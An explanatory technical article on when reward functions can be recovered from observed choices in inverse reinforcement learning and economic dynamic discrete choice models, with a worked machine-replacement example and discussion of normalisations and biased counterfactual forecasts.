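# Identifiability of reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

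## Inferring a reward from observed choices

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Economists study the inverse problem under the name dynamic discrete choice estimation. The choices are "discrete" because the agent picks from a finite list, and "dynamic" because each choice affects the situations the agent faces later.

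*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions applications of inverse reinforcement learning to workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. In each case the data record situations and choices, but never the reward. A choice reflects both what the agent gets now and what it expects later, so many different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

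*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring a reward from observed choices to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. The landmark study in economics is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which examines the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept or replaced the engine in each bus. Operations researchers had long computed the best replacement plan from known costs. Rust described his task as the "inverse" problem of inferring the costs from the replacements.

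Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems optimise. They called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. The economics and machine learning literatures then developed largely apart but arrived at much the same equations, as the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows. Economists still mostly want to predict the effects of changes in government policy, while machine learning researchers mostly want to train agents from expert demonstrations.

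### The decision problem

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In each period the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The next state s′ occurs with transition probability p(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The states, actions and transition probabilities together make up the environment.

The reward r(s,a) is what the agent gets in one period from taking action a in state s. Economists call it flow utility or flow payoff. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on next period's value relative to this period's reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten periods away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward today. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Economists call these probabilities conditional choice probabilities. The value function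 V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward under the agent's policy.

One more quantity ties these together. The action value Q(s,a) adds the reward of an action to the discounted value that the agent expects to have next period:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ V(s′) | s,a ]

Here E stands for the average over next states, weighted by the transition probabilities.

A perfectly consistent maximiser would always take the action with the highest Q in a given state, but recorded choices vary more than that. If Zurcher had considered only mileage, he would have replaced every engine at one fixed threshold, yet Rust found replacements at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. The randomness has to be part of the decision problem itself. Rust thought it incoherent to compute the optimal rule and then add random errors, because the analyst would first assume that the agent optimises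 and then assume that it departs from the optimum at random.

### The soft choice rule

The usual way of putting it there leads to a rule under which an action's probability rises exponentially with its action value:

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a)/λ ) / Σ exp( Q(s,b)/λ )

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. The number λ, which is positive, sets how strongly the choice responds to differences in value. Suppose one of two actions is better by 1. With λ = 1 the agent takes it 73 per cent of the time, with λ = 10 only 52 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.1 practically always. The value of a state under this rule is a smoothed version of the maximum:

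V(s) = λ log Σ exp( Q(s,b)/λ )

This V counts slightly more than the rewards r, because it includes whatever makes the agent's choice random (a bonus or a passing taste, as explained below). Dividing the probabilities of two actions gives the equation on which most later arguments rest:

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

So choice frequencies measure differences in action value within a state.

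Q and V are defined in terms of each other, but the equations still have exactly one solution. Kang proves that applying the equations to any two guesses at Q reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating the step therefore makes every guess converge to the same solution. A reward, an environment, γ and λ together determine exactly one policy, but this result doesn't establish whether the policy determines the reward.

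### Two readings of the same formulas

Machine learning researchers usually read the rule as the behaviour of an agent that gets something for being unpredictable. On top of its reward it receives, each period, λ times the entropy of its policy, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. In each state the agent then looks for the probabilities q(a) that maximise

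Σ q(a) Q(s,a) + λ H(q)

Increasing q(a) slightly changes the objective at a rate of Q(s,a) − λ log q(a), minus a constant that is the same for every action. At the optimum, moving probability between actions cannot improve the objective, so Q(s,a) − λ log q(a) must be equal across actions. Solving for q(a) gives a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is the soft choice rule. The common value is V(s), which equals the smoothed maximum above because the probabilities sum to one.

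Economists derive the same choice probabilities from an agent that never randomises. Each action carries an extra payoff ε(a), a passing taste or circumstance that the agent sees and the observer does not, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). These payoffs are drawn independently across actions and periods from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale λ, which has a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable. Kang shows the calculation for λ = 1. The probability that every Q(s,a) + ε(a) lies below a given number is a product of double exponentials. Their exponents add, so the maximum has a Gumbel distribution with mean log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is again V(s). The soft choice rule gives the probability that a given action has the highest total.

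An agent with a taste for randomness and an agent with hidden Gumbel tastes are equivalent because the first agent's entropy bonus equals the second agent's average taste for the actions it takes. In the periods when the second agent takes action a in state s, its taste for a averages −λ log π(a|s). This average is large for rare actions because the agent takes an otherwise unattractive action only when its taste for that action happens to be strong. Averaged over all actions, weighted by their probabilities, it equals the entropy bonus λH.

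Kang points out that no record of states and actions can distinguish a person who values the entropy of their own policy from one who has hidden tastes, but the two are not equally plausible as descriptions of a person. Rawat and Rust prefer hidden tastes because they see no clear reason why anyone should care about that entropy. However, the hidden-taste reading requires that tastes not persist, so that once the observer knows the current state, last month's unseen circumstances don't help predict this month's. Rust himself called this a strong assumption, and it would fail for an engine with a persistent rattle that never shows up in the mileage.

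### A machine to keep or replace

The running example is a simplified version of Zurcher's problem. A machine is either new (N) or worn (W), and in every period its operator either keeps it or replaces it. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and λ = 1.

| State | Action | State in the next period | Observed probability of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | keep | N or W, with probability 0.5 each | 0.8 |
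| N | replace | N | 0.2 |
| W | keep | W | 0.4 |
| W | replace | N | 0.6 |

The log of the ratio of two choice frequencies equals the difference between the actions' values. In state N, the value of keeping exceeds that of replacing by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. In state W, it is lower by 0.405, since log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. The operator's average hidden taste for the chosen action is −log 0.2 = 1.609 when replacing a new machine and −log 0.8 = 0.223 when keeping it. Weighting these averages by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.500, the entropy of the policy in state N.

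Writing out the action values in state W shows what the observer is up against:

−0.405 = [ r(W,keep) − r(W,replace) ] − 0.9 · [ V(N) − V(W) ]

The operator tends to replace a worn machine. This may be because a worn machine is expensive to run or because a new one has higher expected future rewards, and we can infer only the combined effect from the data.

### Estimation, identification and horizons

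An observer may be unable to recover the reward for two separate reasons. The first is a shortage of data. Under the policy in the table, the machine is new in 60 per cent of periods in the long run, so a log of 1,000 periods would contain about 600 decisions in state N and 400 in state W. Counting how often the operator keeps the machine in each state would then give the two probabilities with standard errors of about 0.016 and 0.024. A million periods would make these errors negligible. The same counting yields the transition probabilities, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state; the soft choice rule helps because it gives every action some chance. Recovering the policy and the environment from a finite sample in this way is called estimation.

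A reward is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Cao and colleagues ask whether the reward can be determined from exact knowledge of the policy and the transition probabilities, assuming the agent follows the soft choice rule. If it can't be, a larger sample or a better algorithm won't change that.

The inferred reward depends heavily on the stated assumptions. Analysts often take γ as known. They also tend to assume that the agent's beliefs about the transitions match the actual frequencies, which economists call rational expectations and Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. Setting λ = 1 when λ is unknown is less restrictive. It only fixes the unit of reward, because multiplying λ and every reward by the same number leaves the policy unchanged.

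The decision horizon, the last period the agent cares about, is easily confused with the data horizon, the last period the observer sees. Zurcher's maintenance records run from December 1974 to May 1985, while Rust modelled him as planning over an infinite future. Data that stop before the agent's decision horizon form a short panel, however many periods they cover. To analyse a short panel, a researcher may need a terminal value, the value assigned to each state where the model or the data stop. The machine's operator has no last period, and the policy in the table is the same in every period.

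### What the reward is for

Someone who only wants to copy the operator needs to know the policy, but not what the operator wants. A device that keeps new machines with probability 0.8 and worn ones with probability 0.4 reproduces the operator's behaviour in this environment. Machine learning researchers call this approach imitation learning.

A counterfactual, which predicts behaviour under a changed reward, environment or discount factor, is different. Suppose a cheaper make of machine wears out with probability 0.8 per period instead of 0.5. Keeping a new machine now leads to state W more often, so Q(N,keep) changes. V(N) and V(W) change too, because all later machines also wear out faster. The old frequencies of 0.8 and 0.4 depended on the old values and cannot be updated without knowing the rewards. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique: people's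 decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a model that only summarises past decisions will fail when a government changes its policy.

Rawat and Rust use Danish car taxes as a practical example. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that researchers cannot tell from past data what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could together leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

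The accuracy of a forecast based on inferred preferences depends on the accuracy of those preferences, which can be wrong even when they fit past choices perfectly. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is inferred from city traffic. If the estimation confuses what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city and badly on country roads.

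## All the rewards that fit the same behaviour

The operator's choices mix present rewards with future values, and Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their first theorem establishes that there is exactly one reward under which an agent with the soft choice rule follows the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

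r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[ v(s′) | s,a ]

The theorem requires every action to have a nonzero probability and γ to be below 1. Only v is unknown on the right-hand side, and the behaviour does not restrict it.

### Why the formula holds

Suppose that a reward r produces the policy π. By the definition of V, the denominator in the soft choice rule equals exp(V(s)/λ), so taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting r(s,a) + γ · E[ V(s′) | s,a ] for Q(s,a) and rearranging gives the formula above, with v equal to V, the value function of r. Every reward that produces π therefore has this form.

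It remains to show that every choice of v works. Pick any v, compute r from the formula, and try v as a guess at the value function. The terms for the next state cancel, and the action values become

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ v(s′) | s,a ] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s)

The smoothed maximum of these action values is

λ log Σ exp( Q(s,a)/λ ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to one. The guess reproduces itself, and since the equations for Q and V have only one solution, as Kang proved, v must be the value function. The soft choice rule then gives each action the probability exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), which is π(a|s).

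Counting makes the result intuitive. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one per state. Giving the agent more actions does not reduce this number, since each extra action in a state adds one unknown reward and one observed probability.

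One of the free numbers hardly matters, because adding a constant c to v in every state raises every reward by (1 − γ)c without changing how the rewards compare with each other.

### The machine's family of rewards

The machine has four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities, so v(N) and v(W) are free. Let D = v(N) − v(W) be the amount by which the operator values having a new machine above having a worn one, counting everything from now on. The formula gives

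r(N,keep) − r(N,replace) = log 4 + 0.45D = 1.386 + 0.45D

r(W,keep) − r(W,replace) = log(2/3) + 0.9D = −0.405 + 0.9D

Replacing a worn machine guarantees a new one next period, which gains the operator D then, or 0.9D after discounting. A new machine has an even chance of staying new if the operator keeps it, so replacing it gains only half as much.

The table below lists four members of the family, with v(W) set to zero. All four produce exactly the observed behaviour.

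| | D = −1 | D = 0 | D = 0.45 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(N,keep) | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| r(N,replace) | −1.71 | −1.61 | −1.56 | −1.41 |
| r(W,keep) | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| r(W,replace) | 0.39 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −2.31 |
| Keep minus replace in W | −1.31 | −0.41 | 0.00 | 1.39 |

With D = 2, replacing a worn machine gives less immediate reward than running it for another period, but the operator often replaces it because a new machine is worth so much more afterwards. With D = 0, the operator is indifferent to which machine comes next and replaces worn ones because doing so gives more immediate reward. With D = −1, the immediate reward for replacing a worn machine is high enough that the operator does so even though it leads to a less valuable state. The difference in W changes sign at D = 0.45, so even with unlimited records of this operator, we cannot tell whether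 running a worn machine for a period is better or worse than replacing it.

An engineer would immediately reject D = −1, but only by using knowledge about machines that the records do not contain. Economists often add such knowledge by fixing the reward of one action. Even the weak assumption that a new machine is worth at least as much as a worn one can be useful. It implies that D is not negative and that the immediate reward for keeping a new machine is at least 1.386 higher than for replacing it.

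### Potential shaping

Moving from one member of the family to another means replacing v by v + h, for some function h of the state. The reward then changes by

h(s) − γ · E[ h(s′) | s,a ]

Machine learning researchers call this change potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it because designers often add bonuses to a reward to make a program learn faster, and a badly chosen bonus can change what the program learns to do. Klassen's lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote an example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who taught a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the program for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

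Potential shaping avoids this because moving away from the goal costs as much as moving towards it earned, apart from discounting. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards are

[ h(s₀) − γh(s₁) ] + γ[ h(s₁) − γh(s₂) ] + γ²[ h(s₂) − γh(s₃) ] + …

Everything cancels except h(s₀), which the agent collects whatever it does, so the addition gives it no reason to behave differently. (Ng and colleagues use the opposite sign, with a potential Φ equal to −h.) The addition adds h(s) to the value of every action in state s. The best action therefore stays the best, and the soft choice probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between action values within a state.

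Ng and colleagues showed that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, and that no other kind of bonus guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment. Cao and colleagues showed that, for a single known environment and an agent that follows the soft choice rule, shaping generates all the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour. In economics, Rust had already shown in a 1994 handbook chapter, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*, that adding a term of this form to the flow utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

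### Perfectly optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell's paper of 2000 dealt with an agent that never deviates from the best action, and with rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result in matrix form. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy π, and P_a the matrix when it takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a, all entries of the following list are at least zero:

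(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R

Here R is the list of rewards and I is the identity matrix. The value of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. Multiplying V by P_π − P_a gives the expected value of the next state under the policy's action minus its expected value under a. The inequalities therefore require that the agent never gains by departing from the policy for a single step.

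If an operator always replaces the machine, the inequalities reduce to R(N) ≥ R(W), and every pair of rewards in that order fits. If the operator instead always keeps new machines and always replaces worn ones, keeping a new machine is optimal only if V(W) ≥ V(N), and replacing a worn one only if V(N) ≥ V(W). The values must therefore be equal, and so must the rewards. A reward that depends only on the state cannot include the cost of replacement, so the only rewards that fit this sensible maintenance plan make the operator indifferent between keeping and replacing.

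Constant rewards satisfy the inequalities for any policy, because they make every action optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no number of further experiments can rule out constant rewards. An indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with real goals, so any method that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents that have goals.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Amin and Singh consider this as unimportant as the choice between dollars and cents. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in four states describe the same incentives. They call the ambiguity due to constant rewards and changes of unit representational unidentifiability. They call the remaining ambiguity, where two rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in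 another, experimental unidentifiability.

Even when the reward may depend on the action, perfect behaviour reveals less than noisy behaviour. Take the operator who always keeps new machines and always replaces worn ones, and let D be the difference in value under that plan. The observer can infer only that

r(N,keep) − r(N,replace) ≥ 0.45D

r(W,keep) − r(W,replace) ≤ 0.9D

For the noisy operator, we could use the data to replace both inequalities with equations. If the agent behaves perfectly, choosing a value function still determines the rewards of the actions it takes, but the rewards of the other actions need only be low enough to make those actions no better. The observer learns that replacing a new machine is a mistake, but not how bad a mistake it is.

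The noisy operator's mistakes provide the missing information about how far apart the action values are. Replacing new machines 20 per cent of the time implies a gap of 1.386, while replacing them 2 per cent of the time would imply a gap of 3.89. The same frequencies rule out a constant reward, which would lead the operator to keep and replace machines equally often. They also determine the scale of the rewards relative to λ, since doubling every reward without changing λ would change the choice probabilities.

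This works only if the noise depends on how much reward a mistake would lose. An operator who picked an action at random in a fixed tenth of all periods, however bad the mistake, would reveal no more about the reward than a perfect one. It also takes a lot of data when noise is rare. With λ = 0.1 and a gap of 1 between two actions, the agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 decisions, so an observer with a few hundred records would probably see only perfect behaviour.

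### What other kinds of data reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) places these cases in a common framework. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns what an observer with unlimited data would see. If two rewards produce the same output, the observer cannot tell them apart. Each data source therefore sorts all possible rewards into groups, and larger groups mean more ambiguous data.

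Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. If the operator keeps a new machine, it is equally likely to stay new or wear out. A reward of 1 if it stays new and −1 if it wears out averages zero, the same as no reward, so it leads to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves all such averages a redistribution. A redistribution can also change the rewards of impossible transitions by any amount. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, no redistribution is possible.

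Their data sources include comparisons, in which a person sees two recorded paths through the environment and picks the better one. In the noisy version, the person is more likely to pick the path with the higher total discounted reward, and the probability has the same exponential form as in the soft choice rule. The table shows some of their results.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that make no difference to the data |
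|---|---|
| Action values Q(s,a) | Redistribution |
| Policy of an agent with the soft choice rule | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Total reward of every complete path | Shaping with h = 0 in the starting states; changes to transitions that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with the same h in all starting states; changes to transitions that the agent can never reach |
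| Noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions |

If an agent chooses noisily now but values the future as if it will act perfectly from the next period on, its policy leaves the same freedom in the reward as under the soft choice rule. But a given policy leads to different candidate rewards under the two rules, so an observer who assumes the wrong rule will search the wrong set of rewards.

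Comparisons of fragments reveal the most because they can isolate a single step. Suppose a person chooses between one transition with reward R and an empty fragment, which has a total reward of zero. If the person picks the transition 73 per cent of the time, and the noise has scale 1, then R = log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. The machine's operator never faces such a choice, because every action leads to further steps with their own rewards.

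Noise helps here too, because someone who compared fragments perfectly would pick the transition every time, and the observer would learn only that R is positive. Perfect comparisons reveal the order of the fragments but not how much better one is than another. In a random environment, the order may not be enough even to find the best policy. For example, an observer who knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C can't tell whether B is better than an even gamble between A and C.

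### When the ambiguity is harmless

Someone who infers a reward usually wants to use it for something, such as finding the best policy. Skalse and colleagues treat this use as another function of the reward. If all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for that use, the ambiguity does no harm, and the observer can use any of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a result that covers many such uses in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two rewards rank all policies in an environment in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Data from an agent with the soft choice rule determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so all the rewards that fit the data rank policies in that environment the same way.

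The machine's candidates with D = 0 and D = 2 illustrate this. Counting only rewards and not the operator's hidden tastes, keeping new machines and replacing worn ones has a value of −3.12 from a new machine if D = 0, and −1.12 if D = 2. Never replacing the machine has a value of −7.90 if D = 0, and −5.90 if D = 2. The values differ by 2 for both policies, as they would for any other policy that starts with a new machine, so a firm automating its maintenance could use either candidate.

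Optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee. Skalse and Abate show that the rewards that fit it all have the same optimal policies but can rank the other policies differently, except in an environment with a single state and only two actions. If the operator never makes mistakes, replacing every machine could be nearly as good as the best plan or far worse than never replacing any, depending on which of these rewards is the true one. Learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so a firm would want to know how bad the alternatives are.

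The ambiguity matters once the environment changes. Suppose the operator switches to the cheaper make of machine, which wears out with probability 0.8 per period, while the four rewards stay the same. If D = 0, the future doesn't affect the operator's choices, so the operator still keeps 80 per cent of new machines and 40 per cent of worn ones. If D = 2, the advantage of a new machine shrinks from 2 to 1.64 because the machine doesn't last as long, and the operator now keeps 75 per cent of new machines and 48 per cent of worn ones. Both candidates fit the old records equally well, so those records cannot show which forecast is right.

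If the reward can also depend on the next state, the forecast can be off by any amount. In the candidate with D = 0, keeping a new machine has an average reward of −0.22. The operator could instead receive −0.22 + t if the machine stays new and −0.22 − t if it wears out, for any number t. When the two outcomes are equally likely, t cancels and the average is still −0.22. With the cheaper make, the average becomes −0.22 − 0.6t, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, for any chosen average, there is a reward that fits the old data perfectly and has that average in the new environment. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action eliminates t but leaves D free.

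## Fixing the reward of one action

The data leave one number per state undetermined, so recovering a unique reward function requires one assumption per state. Economists usually choose a reference action and set its reward to a known value in every state, most often zero. They call this a normalisation, which makes it sound like a harmless choice of units.

Fixing the reward of one action is harmless in static choice. If γ = 0, behaviour depends only on the differences between the rewards available in a state, so setting one of them to zero just sets a baseline for the others. Chou (2016), in *Identification and Linear Estimation of General Dynamic Programming Discrete Choice Models*, traces the habit of normalising to this analogy and explains why it fails when choices affect future states. A forward-looking agent also cares about which state comes next, and the value of that state depends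 partly on the fixed action's reward there. Making that reward the same in every state therefore changes the estimated effect of today's choice on future rewards.

### What the observer has to know

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed exactly what the observer must assume to recover the rewards of the other actions. In their model, the observer sees two periods of decisions and must assume the distribution of the hidden tastes, the discount factor, the reference action's reward in the first period and its value in the second. Given these assumptions, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. If the observer changes any of them, another set fits equally well, so the data cannot rule out any of these assumptions.

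The reference action's value in the second period covers everything that happens afterwards, which is why it needs an assumption of its own. In a stationary model such as the machine's, the same rewards recur forever, and fixing the reference reward in every state settles the future too. (Data that end before the agent's horizon bring the difficulty back.)

Magnac and Thesmar also showed what remains identified if the observer knows the taste distribution and γ but nothing about the reference action. It is a comparison of two plans: take some action now and the reference action next period, or take the reference action both times. Let replacing be the reference action and suppose the machine is worn. Keeping it now and replacing it next period leads to a new machine two periods from now, and so does replacing twice. The later future is the same, and the two plans differ only in their rewards:

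[ r(W,keep) + 0.9 r(W,replace) ] − [ r(W,replace) + 0.9 r(N,replace) ] = 0.58

Every reward that fits the operator's behaviour satisfies this equation. The number comes from the choice frequencies. The observed difference in action values, −0.405, is for an operator who chooses freely next period. Committing to replacement before seeing that period's tastes lowers the operator's expected value by −log 0.6 = 0.511 if the machine is worn and by −log 0.2 = 1.609 if it is new. Subtracting the discounted loss for a worn machine and adding the one for a new machine gives −0.405 − 0.9 × 0.511 + 0.9 × 1.609 = 0.58.

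### Solving for the other rewards

The same commitment cost leads to a formula for all the remaining rewards. Call the reference action J, and let ψ_a be the list, with one entry per state, of −λ log π(a|s), the average cost of committing to action a. For a stationary environment in which J always has a reward of zero, Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, derive

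r_a = (ψ_J − ψ_a) + γ (P_J − P_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹ ψ_J

(Their draft prints the first difference the other way round, but their finite-horizon formula and the machine's numbers both require this order.)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The value of a state is the value of committing to J plus ψ_J, the value lost by that commitment. Since J has zero reward, V = ψ_J + γP_J V, and therefore V = (I − γP_J)⁻¹ψ_J. The normalisation thus lets the observer compute the unknown value function from choice frequencies. Multiplying V by P_J − P_a gives the expected value of the next state after J minus that after a, and γ discounts it. The first bracket equals λ log(π(a|s)/π(J|s)), the observed difference in action values. Adding the discounted term to this difference removes the two actions' effects on future value and leaves the reward of a.

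Setting the reward of replacing to zero simplifies the calculation. A replaced machine is always new in the next period, and committing to replace a new machine lowers the value by 1.609 every period, so V(N) = 1.609/(1 − 0.9) = 16.09. For a worn machine, V(W) = 0.511 + 0.9 × 16.09 = 15.00. The advantage D of a new machine is 1.10, and the rewards for keeping are 1.386 + 0.45 × 1.10 = 1.88 in state N and −0.405 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.58 in state W.

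If the observer sets the reward of keeping to zero instead, the same steps give V(N) = 7.90 and V(W) = 9.16, so D = −1.26. The table compares the two solutions.

| | Replace set to zero | Keep set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| r(N,keep) | 1.88 | 0 |
| r(N,replace) | 0 | −0.82 |
| r(W,keep) | 0.58 | 0 |
| r(W,replace) | 0 | 1.54 |
| Keep minus replace in N | 1.88 | 0.82 |
| Keep minus replace in W | 0.58 | −1.54 |
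| Probability of keeping in N and W, γ = 0.9 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.40 |
| Probability of keeping in N and W, γ = 0 | 0.87 and 0.64 | 0.69 and 0.18 |

Both solutions reproduce the records exactly, but they give different predictions for an operator who stops caring about the future, perhaps because the firm is about to close. The share of worn machines that this operator keeps rises from 40 to 64 per cent under one solution and falls to 18 per cent under the other. Economists make forecasts of this kind. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) mentions a study by Conlon (2012) of how the market for LCD televisions would have evolved if buyers had been short-sighted.

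### What the zeros assume

The level of the fixed reward doesn't affect the forecasts. If replacing has a reward of −5 in both states, every reward is 5 lower than in the table's first column and all the forecasts stay the same. The assumption that replacing has the *same* reward in both states does matter. It is plausible if the operator scraps the old machine, but false if a dealer pays more for a nearly new trade-in. Suppose replacing a new machine brings in ρ more than replacing a worn one. Then D = 1.10 + ρ, and the reward for keeping a worn machine exceeds the reward for replacing it by 0.58 + 0.9ρ. With ρ = 1, the short-sighted operator would keep 82 per cent of worn machines.

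Setting the reward of keeping to zero means assuming that a worn machine runs as well as a new one. The only remaining explanation for the operator's readiness to replace worn machines is that replacing a worn machine has a reward 2.36 higher than replacing a new one. An engineer would reject this as quickly as the earlier candidate with D = −1.

The observer has to defend whichever restriction they choose, though they can choose the one that is easiest to defend. Arcidiacono and Miller show that the observer may use a different reference action in each state and set its reward to any number, and some reward function will still fit the observed behavior. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add that any other set of restrictions that determines the rewards is equivalent to stating the reference action's reward in each state.

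### Entry costs, scrap values and biased forecasts

In studies of firms entering and leaving markets, the estimated numbers can be far from what their names suggest. A firm pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost while it operates, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, working paper 2013, journal version 2014) proves that entry and exit decisions reveal only two combinations of these three quantities, even when the researcher already knows the firm's variable profits. One is the entry cost minus the scrap value. The other is the fixed cost plus the entry cost minus the discounted scrap value expected next period.

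Most applied studies set the scrap value to zero. Their reported entry cost is then the true entry cost minus the scrap value, and their reported fixed cost includes the current scrap value minus the discounted scrap value expected next period. Others set the fixed cost to zero, which adds the discounted fixed costs of operating forever to both the entry cost and the scrap value. These estimates correctly measure the combinations, but problems arise when someone treats a combination as a cost in its own right and changes part of it.

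Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulated this with firms that must buy land to enter a market and sell it when they leave. At a land price of 10, the true entry cost is 16.5, but a researcher who sets the scrap value to zero would estimate 6. They then lowered the average land price by 10 per cent. At any given current price, firms would now expect lower future prices, so potential entrants would wait and existing firms would be more inclined to sell. The normalised model predicts the opposite. Its firms have no scrap value to lose, and it attributes too much of the effect of land prices to running costs, so cheaper land makes staying in business look more attractive. At a land price of 10, its predicted probability of entry rises from 5.3 to 7.3 per cent, although the true probability falls.

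Kalouptsidi and colleagues set up a similar example to compare two subsidies. In a market with medium demand, a firm outside enters with probability 87.5 per cent and a firm inside stays with probability 80.9 per cent. One subsidy takes 0.9 off the entry cost, and the other takes off 10 per cent. Since the true entry cost is 9, the two subsidies are the same policy.

| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
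|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Entry probability after a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Entry probability after a subsidy of 10% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Probability of staying after a subsidy of 10% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |

All three models give the same result for the subsidy of 0.9. For the percentage subsidy, setting the scrap value to zero turns the policy into a small tax, because 10 per cent of a negative cost is negative. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead inflates the subsidy to 11.35, and the firm appears to profit from repeatedly leaving and re-entering.

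These two examples are simulations, so the truth is known. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a zero restriction on data from American farmland. An earlier study by Scott (2013) had assumed that leaving a field out of crops carries no switching cost, however long the field has been idle. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the resale prices of fields to measure the value function, which made the restriction unnecessary and let them test it, and they rejected it. Under the restriction, the estimated average cost of planting rises from $722 an acre on a field that had crops the year before to $2,584 after one year without them. With the resale prices, it falls from $1,229 to $1,119, which is consistent with farmers benefiting from resting the land, although the margins of error are wide. The two sets of estimates give the same long-run response of land use to higher crop returns, but they give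 responses in opposite directions when replanting becomes more expensive, as it would under a fertiliser tax. The test also requires an assumption, that a field sells for what it is worth to its owner, but it is at least based on market prices.

Chou found a milder distortion in a study of married women's employment. In the forecast without the normalisation, slower growth in husbands' earnings lowers the participation of women with less than the median work experience. Imposing the normalisation almost eliminates this effect.

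### Forecasts that survive every normalisation

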